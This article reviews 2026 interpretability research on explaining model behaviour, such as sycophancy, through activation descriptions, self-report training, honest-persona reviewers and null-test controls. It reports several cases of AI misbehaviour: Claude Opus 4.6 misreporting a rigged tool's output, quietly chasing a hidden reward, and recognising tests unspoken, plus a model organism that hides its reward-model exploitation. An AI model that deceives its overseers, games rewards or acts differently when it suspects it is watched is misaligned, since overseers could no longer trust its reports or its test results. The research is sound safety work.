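While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The system prompt told the model that users couldn't see the tool's output, but that it should report results accurately. Opus correctly answered 491 but misreported the tool's result, never mentioning that the tool had returned a different number.

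The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later returned to that answer. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive.

An attribution graph supported the account of the arithmetic. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the question. When it answered, it drew on both its earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The graph doesn't show whether the model planned to deceive, so that conclusion depends only on the descriptions.

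The same combination of methods could help when a user supplies the number. If the user had said 492, a description and a graph might show that the model's own result, 491, had determined the answer. If the user had correctly said 491, the description would probably mention 491 whether the model had calculated the number or taken it from the user. The investigator would then need the graph to find out how much of the support for the answer came from the user's number.

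### Changing the description to change the answer

Researchers can also test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one task, the user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but a line of code in the system prompt gives a reward for even numbers. Opus always gives an odd number when that line is absent, but almost always gives an even one when it is present, and never mentions the reward. The descriptions suggest that the model knows even numbers earn a reward, suspects a test, and is still weighing both kinds of answer.

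Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description at the end of the line of code and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model at that one token:

d = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ d / ‖d‖

The researchers averaged the difference over five descriptions of the same activation. Steering with this average made Opus give odd numbers much more often, and it worked better than steering with a random vector. The edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", and every answer was still a number, so the steering could not have worked just by making Opus more likely to write "penalty".

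They interpret this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) proposes a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers earn a penalty. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief. The weaker interpretation may be enough for someone who wants to know what caused an answer.

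The behaviour is also fragile. How often Opus chose even numbers depended on the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

A similar edit to a poem succeeded only about half the time. Opus was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the descriptions, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They then steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. With strong enough steering, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing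 the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A description can therefore be right about a plan even if the activation it comes from has little effect on the output.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic also uses these descriptions to look for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use as blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer in one run and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning that this was a test, but a description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

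To measure how common test awareness is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model check the tokens' descriptions for signs of it. They flagged a whole transcript if even one description showed such signs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports signs of awareness in 16 per cent of tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion in them. The figure was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent for ordinary use of claude.ai.

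As expected, the measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. Across eleven tests, rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way. Some of the descriptions for SWE-bench did name the benchmark's format. These experiments can't clearly separate recognising a familiar format from believing that one's behaviour is under scrutiny.

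The percentages are hard to interpret because one positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, which magnifies small error rates. If each description had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. Comparing settings is more informative, and the low rate for ordinary use suggests that false alarms were rare there. The method also misses cases where the model is suspicious. In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than suspicion appeared in the descriptions, and even descriptions of tokens right next to an openly stated suspicion showed none. A reason's absence from a description is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked that reason.

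### Auditing the model with a hidden goal

The researchers also tried the method on the model organism that Marks and colleagues had trained to seek high scores from reward models. They gave an automated investigator, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. To succeed, the investigator had to establish in its report that the model had learned about reward models' biases and was exploiting them, not just identify a symptom such as adding chocolate to recipes.

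The investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder, even without access to the data that had created the flaw. With other tools, including sparse autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. In a typical success, it prompted the model to show one of its quirks, read the autoencoder's descriptions of activations across the reply, and found one that linked the quirk to known biases of reward models. The descriptions mainly helped it connect the quirks it had found to a common cause, and didn't help it find significantly more of them.

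The results depended on the layer. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network produced text that mentioned reward models. One for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text that mentioned particular biases but not the goal behind them, so an investigator who tried only that layer could have missed the root cause.

The verbaliser was a copy of the flawed model, so it had already learned from the documents about the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard the result as drawing out what the model knows. For an audit, it may not matter whether the knowledge came from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights, as long as the investigator finds the flaw. The source matters a great deal when explaining one reply, because the verbaliser could mention a goal that played no part in producing that reply.

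### False details and reliable themes

The descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 described a passage about Korean historical records as citing a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details, though the false details were usually related to the subject. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and put little weight on any one detail.

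Other researchers have found similar errors. Denamganaï cites a study of Qwen3.6-27B by Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that nearly every description contained at least one claim that the surrounding text contradicted. They concluded that these errors give us little reason to trust the claims we can't check. A claim like "The model is agreeing to please the user" is hard to check against the conversation, unlike "The user says the answer is 6", and nobody knows whether such claims are wrong more or less often than the ones we can check.

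A description can still be a good source of hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had begun to represent the user as a Russian speaker long before it switched languages, and often before the prompt gave any plausible reason to. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They could trust the descriptions' theme in this case because these examples were independent evidence for it.

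Searching for such themes takes a lot of computation because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

A verbaliser is a full language model, so it may add its own knowledge to what it reads from an activation. Suppose a user claims that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the target model agrees. A verbaliser that recognises the topic could write that the capital is Canberra even if the target model never retrieved that fact while answering. An investigator would then wrongly conclude that the target model had retrieved the right answer and suppressed it.

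Millicent Li and colleagues examine this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). As Denamganaï summarises their results, a model that reads only the conversation can solve the existing tests of these methods, and the text a verbaliser produces often reflects its own knowledge instead of the target model's. High scores on those tests therefore don't show that a method has extracted anything from the activation that couldn't be inferred from the conversation.

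Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a partial reply. Their verbaliser sees one activation and no conversation, so it has less material for further inferences than a model that can read everything. They also suggest that it is less likely than an oracle to guess, because it isn't given a question that could hint at the answer. But they accept that it could still infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

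Some newer evidence suggests that descriptions of activations add something to the original text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the original text or descriptions of its own activations from reading that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all 32 wordings of the question. The activations therefore seem to hold clues that the model can't use when asked directly. However, this doesn't show whether Qwen or the verbaliser drew the conclusion. Qwen's activations might represent only certain features of style, from which the verbaliser infers, for example, that the writer's first language is Japanese.

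### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a description explains anything. In their example, a description makes two claims: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector. The score measures whether a description identifies the right activation, but an explanation must also be correct about what the activation does.

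One possible reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in the original research, deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing true ones harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. This suggests that the score favours truth on average. But the trend was noisy, and Šekrst and Geld point out that the deleted claims were all about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. Removing false claims related to the subject also did more harm than removing unrelated false claims, as we would expect if the score rewards closeness in meaning.

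Zhang and Turner (2026) provide stronger evidence for the criticism. They changed only the warm-start examples, so that one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B began by making implausible claims. After full training, Denamganaï reports, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. A language model judged 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the standard version's. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well even when one makes far fewer plausible claims. Training after the warm start also lowered the standard version's share of plausible claims, from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent.

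Neither side treats reconstruction as proof. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked each of their case studies with another method and recommend that others do the same. Šekrst and Geld reply that this check is unavailable where people most need it, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden goals. Sycophancy is easier to check, because we can use the reversal test when a description indicates that the model is following the user.

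### Whether a description reveals that a hint caused the answer

Two evaluations from late 2026 tested whether these descriptions would help someone learn why a model gave its answer. Denamganaï first asked the simpler question of whether a reader could use them to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. The experiment used autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B (96 real conversations) and Gemma-3-12B (93). Each true account, such as a sentence about what the user had asked for, appeared alongside up to eight false versions that changed one or two of its claims. A language model read the autoencoder's description and picked the account that the description supported.

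Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so the experiment also measured how well the reader did with a description from the wrong conversation. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right description covers:

gain = (score − score with wrong description) / (1 − score with wrong description)

Qwen's scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 0.052/0.437, or about 12 per cent. Gemma's gain was about 25 per cent. When given the conversation itself, the reader gained 92 to 100 per cent. The descriptions worked much better when the false accounts came from other conversations, so they usually contained enough information to identify the right conversation but omitted or blurred the details that separated the true account from close alternatives.

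Denamganaï then tested whether descriptions reveal the cause of an answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with no chain of thought, first without a hint and then with one. In one example, Qwen answered B without a hint and switched to D when a professor suggested D. In the matching control, the professor suggested B and Qwen kept its answer. Qwen gave the hinted answer in both cases, so the hinted conversation alone doesn't show whether the hint changed the answer.

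A linear probe could separate the two cases from the activation just before the answer. On general exam questions, its AUROC was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. No method that read the descriptions gained more than 8 per cent. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, but its only instruction was "Describe this text", which was not among its training questions. A direct question about the hint might have produced a more useful answer.

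The experiment covers only two fairly small models. It also reads only one token per reply, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint. As in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, the probe may have detected how plausible the suggested option was to the model rather than the hint's effect. Even so, the descriptions did not mention an obvious feature of the prompt that had often changed the answer.

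Bazzani and Mossing designed their test around a similar question, whether a model that repeats a user's false claim is being sycophantic or is confused. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with a black square beside the right answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. They kept 438 mistakes where Qwen chose the marked answer but was right without the mark, and 438 where it gave the same wrong answer either way. The questions in the two groups were equally difficult. Another model then read a description of the activation at the last square and estimated how likely the mark was to have caused the mistake.

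Performance on the hint test improved early in training and then levelled off. Bazzani and Mossing tried to raise it by giving the verbaliser activations from many layers and from earlier tokens, and by rewarding accurate claims during a short final phase of training. These changes improved results on most of their other tests, but not on this one. The reward also made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Longer training made the descriptions worse at revealing how Qwen solved maths problems, although reconstruction kept improving.

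They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen et al., 2026), which found that several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than using the transcript alone to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

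Denamganaï's probe results suggest instead that the activation contains the information, but the verbaliser omits it because including it does little to improve reconstruction. This assumes that the probes did detect the hint's effect. A hint can determine an answer while accounting for only a small part of the vector. Denamganaï proposes adding a second training objective that would reward descriptions for helping a reader distinguish true accounts from similar false ones, but has not yet tested it.

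## Training models to report their own reasons

The translations of activations rarely mentioned the hint or opinion that had changed an answer. A more direct approach is to train a model to answer questions about its own reasons and check its answers against experiments. For example, after a model agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 6, we could ask it, "If the user had said 5, would you have answered 5?" We can find out by running the original prompt with 5 in place of 6, then train the model on thousands of similar questions.

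Unlike a chain of thought, a trained report comes after the answer, often in a separate conversation. It can't have influenced the answer, so it is useful only if it is accurate.

The case for asking the model itself depends on what the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the privileged access hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's internal states already hold information about its computation, such as intermediate plans, and that the model can use this information more easily than an outsider can. The survey also cites a result against the hypothesis, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

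The main worry is that a model will learn to give the reports that graders rate highly, even when they are false. If graders assume that a careful-looking answer was reached independently, the model can score well by claiming independence whenever its answer looks careful. The human simulator, which reports what people would believe anyway, has the same fault. How vulnerable a method is to this problem depends mostly on where its correct answers come from.

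### Learning from experiments on the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their correct answers from interpretability methods, so nobody had to judge whether a report sounded right. They trained "explainer" models on three kinds of question:

1. **What does this feature represent?** The explainer receives the feature's vector in its prompt, in place of a word. The correct answer is a description that an automated system wrote from the passages that activate the feature.
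2. **What would patching this activation do?** The researchers swapped activations between prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what.
3. **What would removing this hint do?** They ran exam questions with and without a line such as "Hint: The answer is B".

Training minimises −log p(E | q), where q is the question and E is the recorded result. To test whether a model explains itself better than another model can, researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to explain Qwen3-8B. An explanation counts as an exact match only if it correctly states whether the answer changes and, if so, what the new answer is.

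| Exact matches in explaining Qwen3-8B | Patching an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B, trained** | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, trained** | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| **Qwen3-8B, untrained** | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen and Llama each explained their own responses to hints better than the other model did. The gap was smaller for Llama's responses (63.8 against 56.7 per cent). With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores at explaining its own features, while Qwen reached only 24 to 66 per cent of its own final scores. But the older Llama 3 8B, whose activations are very similar, described Llama 3.1's features about as well as Llama 3.1 did, so the advantage on features seems to come from having similar activations.

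In the hint task, the explainer reads only text. It could predict correctly without access to the computation behind the original answer, by working out how it would answer without the hint. This is easier if the model it is explaining is a copy of itself. The task also misses the hard case, where the user is right and removing the user's 6 would not change the answer. Training on prompts that replace the 6 with a 5 would fix this.

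Another difficulty is that training a model to explain itself may change how it behaves, so that its reports describe an earlier version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on fixed labels from its original behaviour, with a penalty for departing from that behaviour:

loss = error in explanations + λ × KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

The behaviour still shifted somewhat. On questions with hints where the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the model's reports matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. A model that had only learned to reproduce its labels would have matched the old behaviour. Patching also linked the reports to the model's behaviour. Swaps that shifted the answer tended to shift the report too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty.

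This is good evidence that a report can depend on the model's own computation and not just on what was rewarded in training. But the effect requires mostly accurate labels. When Guo and colleagues deliberately made some labels wrong, the effect persisted with 30 per cent wrong but collapsed with 40 per cent.

Planted hints are a narrow test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function written as randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". They trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The training improved predictions on new sources of prompts and on the hint test, but a model predicted its own behaviour no better than another model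 trained on the same data did. Models may therefore have an advantage in explaining themselves only on narrower tasks. Training on open-ended explanations, which could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to ask about, gave mixed results.

### Adding an honest persona

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, train a second persona to review what the main model has written. They store the persona's training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off, so training the persona can't change those answers. The researchers then switch the adapter on and add an instruction to review the answer honestly, and the persona writes a review that ends in "PASS" or "FAIL".

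They made the training data in four stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a task and two system prompts, one neutral and one designed to cause misbehaviour. If the task is to review a user's essay, the second prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user.
2. The model under study answers the task with one of these prompts.
3. Claude, which can see the answers to both prompts, writes a review in the first person, as if the model were describing what it did and why.
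4. Claude removes poor examples, including those where the fault is obvious from the answer.

This gave 28,321 examples on 11 topics, including sycophancy. Since Claude writes the reviews, the persona could simply learn to predict them. Showing Claude both answers partly protects against this, because a persona that imitated someone who had read only one answer would miss some of the information Claude had.

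The main test used an open copy of the model organism that seeks high scores from reward models and has learned to deny doing so. Half of the replies showed one of its trained biases.

| | Biased replies caught | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same model, no persona** | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B as reviewer** | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| **Honest persona** | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

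A version trained without topics related to reward-seeking also averaged 96.0 per cent. The persona can bring out knowledge that the model had learned to conceal, and its reviews often named the fictional biases.

These scores don't show that the persona can identify why the model wrote a particular reply. The test counted a reply as biased if it contained behaviour that matched one of the biases. The persona uses the same weights trained on information about those biases, so it could look for them in the text, as a person with a list of them could. The ordinary Llama was not trained on that information or as a reviewer, so it is a weak comparison.

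The best version also processes the conversation again with the adapter on, so it reads altered activations rather than the ones the main model computed. When Dietz and colleagues kept the adapter off until the review, so that the persona read the original activations, average accuracy was only 85 to 87 per cent.

They also tried to estimate how much the persona relies on surface clues. Pairing Gemma 3 12B's replies with the wrong system prompts lowered its persona's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. They then trained and tested a Gemma persona on replies written by Qwen, which it could have no inside knowledge of, and the same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They attribute the remaining 4.7 points to knowledge of the model's own reasoning, but call this estimate approximate. If it is roughly right, surface clues matter about as much as inside knowledge.

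In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided having to guess what a model was thinking by training several hundred copies of it, most with one known behaviour, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make every copy describe its own behaviour. With the adapter on, the same copy of the reward-seeking model described 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, compared with two when the adapter was off, but it never described its underlying goal. The adapter also often produced reports of behaviours that were in its training examples but not in the model being tested, as we would expect if it had partly learned which reports tend to earn credit. The reports describe general tendencies, so even a correct one wouldn't show what caused a particular reply.

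### Testing whether the report and the behaviour share a cause

Researchers can also remove the grader by never training the model on reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this and then examined whether the reports came from the computation they described. They treat a report as accurate if it matches the model's behaviour, and as grounded if the process it describes helped produce the report. A report could be accurate by luck or because of a correlation without being grounded.

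They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products for 100 characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines that differ in noise, price and other attributes. Each character had five random preference weights p, and the training data rewarded the option with the higher score:

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The model saw only the choices, not the weights. The researchers inferred the weights it was using from its own choices, and asked it in separate conversations to report them. After 1,000 training steps, the inferred weights correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but only at 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore learned to make the choices well before it learned to report its weights accurately.

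Not every model showed this delay. In Gemma 4 31B, accurate reports developed either along with the behaviour or not at all. Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or fewer didn't learn to report accurately under the same training. Where the model stores the preferences seems to matter. The later Qwen3-32B checkpoint stored them five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for the parts of the network that put information into words to use them. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate.

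To test for a shared cause, they froze the early and late checkpoints and trained a small adapter on top of each for one new character. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late checkpoint reported accurately. They then compared which parts of each adapter mattered for choosing and for reporting:

1. Give the model a prompt that asks for a choice, and scale the adapter's output by β, which rises from near 0 to near 1 in seven steps.
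2. At each step, compute L, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions with the adapter fully on and those with it partly on.
3. Score each output δ of the adapter by how much it contributes to closing that gap: a = average over β of δ × ∂L/∂(βδ).
4. Average the scores over 50 prompts and join them into one long vector, a_choice.
5. Do the same with prompts that ask for a report, to get a_report, and compute cos(a_choice, a_report).

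This is a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches without running each one. The similarity is high if the same parts of the adapter drive both the choice and the report. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

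To check these estimates, Atkinson and colleagues kept only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest of the adapter, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

Because the measure doesn't require anyone to judge what the report says, this design best addresses the worry about pleasing graders. The measure separates groups of models, but the scores of individual models overlap. All the accurate models were built on the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the early checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints could have contributed. Within the early checkpoint alone, similarity was only weakly correlated (0.20) with how accurately the model reported each character's preferences.

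A shared cause may also fall short of what people mean by introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model introspects only if its report depends on internal states that an outsider couldn't infer from the input, and it represents those states as its own. They re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that a simple classifier given only the input did as well. They also note that accurate reports of trained preferences may come from stored self-knowledge. For example, a model might have learned that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, and use that fact both to choose and to report. Checking why a model agreed with a user doesn't require introspection in this strong sense, but a stored fact such as "I tend to defer to users" wouldn't show whether the model deferred this time.

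### Training on true and false answers

If graders sometimes reward false reports, training might make a model dishonest more generally. In a related test in July 2026, researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer from blog posts whether the author was male or female, and to argue for its conclusion. They made false versions of 284 correct replies by reversing the final answer without changing the reasoning. They trained the model on either the true or the false set, then tested it on unrelated questions, including 90 on subjects that the Chinese state censors.

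After training, the model adopted the state's framing about 14 percentage points less often, whether its training answers had been true or false. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern.

In a stronger version, the researchers used 34 replies that argued persuasively for the wrong answer, although a probe could recover the right one from the model's activations 74 per cent of the time. Training on these replies made the model adopt the state's framing more often but did not change its results on a separate test of lying under pressure.

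These answers were about bloggers, not the model's own reasons, and the experiment covered only one kind of concealed knowledge. Still, it suggests that grading some reports incorrectly wouldn't make a model dishonest in general. Grading them correctly may also have limited benefits, since training on true answers made the model no more honest elsewhere than training on false ones. A model that has learned to report accurately on planted hints may therefore still give unreliable reports about why it agreed that two drugs are safe to combine.

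## Testing whether an internal explanation is right

Probes, interventions, circuit tracing, translated activations and trained self-reports can all produce a convincing account of why a model agreed with a user. Suppose a probe detects deference behind the answer 18 − 12 = 6, and an investigator concludes that the model copied the user's number. To test this, the investigator has to work out which results would contradict the conclusion, then look for them.

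### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scan measures so many places that some will match almost any pattern by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

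*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inside of AI models has this problem and some deeper ones. As a demonstration, the paper replaced all the learned weights in BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model. Some patterns in the activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance.

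Like the salmon's, these correlations arise by chance when researchers run many tests. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. If researchers test each one for a link to sycophancy at a significance threshold of 0.05, about 51 heads will pass even if none has such a link. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.00005.

The probe probably succeeded because a random network still passes on information about its input. Its activations for a sentence containing "awful" differ from those for one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Similarly, the user's 6 would change the activations of a random network, even though that network can neither subtract nor defer to the user.

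A null test checks for this by repeating the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. With B copies, the chance of a result this strong from a random network is estimated by

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The size of the difference also matters. If a probe's AUROC is 0.85 on the real model and averages 0.78 on the random copies, most of its success comes from information that was already in the text.

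Researchers can also shuffle the labels, randomise only some layers, or use a version of the model from partway through training. For sycophancy, a version that doesn't yet defer to users would be especially useful, because a probe that gives a positive result for deference on that version must be detecting something else. These tests don't require training a new model, and several need only a single pass through the network.

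Methods other than probes can also fail a null test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which sparse autoencoders produced apparently meaningful features from random transformers, and in which intervention-based methods produced explanations for random networks.

### When several explanations fit

Passing a null test shows that a result depends on something the model learned, but the explanation of that result may still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model, which should predict the answers to a chosen set of questions. One such question might be what the model would reply if researchers switched off a particular head. The error of an explanation e is

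L(e) = average over questions q of D(what the model does on q, what e predicts for q)

where D measures how far apart the two are. If "the model copies the user's number" makes wrong predictions for 3 of 20 interventions, its error is 0.15. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 36 per cent, so researchers should report that range as well. If even the best explanation they considered has a large error, the right one probably wasn't on their list.

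Sometimes two incompatible explanations both have a small error. The right explanation is then non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence can't single it out. Suppose that a model both calculates 18 − 12 and copies the user's 6, and that either process is enough to produce the answer. Three explanations predict the following replies:

| | Only calculation matters | Only copying matters | Either is enough |
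|---|---|---|---|
| **Switch off copying** | 6 | Another answer | 6 |
| **Switch off calculation** | Another answer | 6 | 6 |

A researcher who suspects that the model calculates its answer might switch off copying, see that the model still answers 6, and take this as confirmation. Another who suspects copying could switch off calculation and draw the opposite conclusion from the same answer. Both predictions are correct, but both explanations are wrong. Researchers need to run both interventions to see that either process alone is enough to produce the answer.

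Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always show which one is right. In models small enough to check every possibility, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour, even among those with the fewest parts.

Probes have a related problem, since many different directions can separate the same training examples but classify new ones differently. Limiting a probe's complexity reduces the number of directions that fit. For interventions, the main remedy is to run a wider variety of them. If several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

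Some researchers object that a network carries out one particular algorithm, which better methods will eventually find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't deny this, but replies that anyone looking for the true algorithm still needs evidence that rules out other candidates.

### Controls and what they rule out

Each control protects against a different mistake:

| Control | What it rules out |
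|---|---|
| **Text-only baseline** | The wording alone explains the detector's score |
| **Held-out topics** | The detector works only on the subjects it was trained on |
| **Random directions** | Any disturbance of the same size would change the answer |
| **Predictions fixed in advance** | The researchers fitted the explanation to the result |
| **Agreement between independent methods** | The result comes from a flaw in one method |
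| **A planted flaw** | The method can't find a cause even when one is known to exist |

The text-only baseline matters because deference often shows in the wording of a reply. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, for example, a classifier that used only word counts beat the activation probe on one of the models.

Testing on new data has overturned some promising results. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a neuron in BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset in 2021. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had predicted that probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret them. The team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that this was mostly false.

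Anthropic used random directions as a control when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Henry, the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, and in more than 80 per cent of them its output included a suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers then steered the model away from directions that they thought represented this suspicion. They found one by comparing the model's activations on a sentence that introduced a scenario as fictional with those on a sentence that introduced it as real. After steering, the suspicion appeared in the output less often, and with some directions the model took the harmful action up to 8 or 9 per cent of the time, while random directions had neither effect.

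The control rules out that any disturbance would have brought back the bad behaviour, but it doesn't show what the directions represent. Nanda and colleagues take the result to show that Sonnet 4.5 recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Under either interpretation, steering the model away from suspecting a test would be expected to increase bad behaviour.

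Fixing a prediction in advance is most useful when the prediction is specific. "These heads carry the user's opinion" is too vague because it is consistent with many possible results. A better prediction would be that replacing the outputs of these heads will reduce agreement by at least 20 percentage points, while replacing those of matched heads will reduce it by less than 5.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are unrelated. If each method wrongly flags 20 per cent of answers that involved no deference, both will flag 4 per cent of those answers if their errors are unrelated, but 20 per cent if their errors always coincide. A probe and a written description of the same activation could both wrongly indicate deference when the question is only hard. Varying the prompt is a more independent check because it measures the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente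 and colleagues used it alongside other interpretability techniques to check their case studies.

### Why success on a planted flaw may not carry over

A model organism lets researchers score a method against a known answer. Marks and colleagues organised an audit in which one group gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to find it. Because these researchers did not know the goal, they could not easily fit their explanation to an expected answer.

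But a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually create it with narrow training data, such as documents that describe the flaw, and this can leave a distinct trace. Ordinary sycophancy probably comes from many small rewards for agreement, and it shares weights with the useful ability to learn from a prompt. A method that found a planted flaw might find no such distinct trace of ordinary sycophancy.

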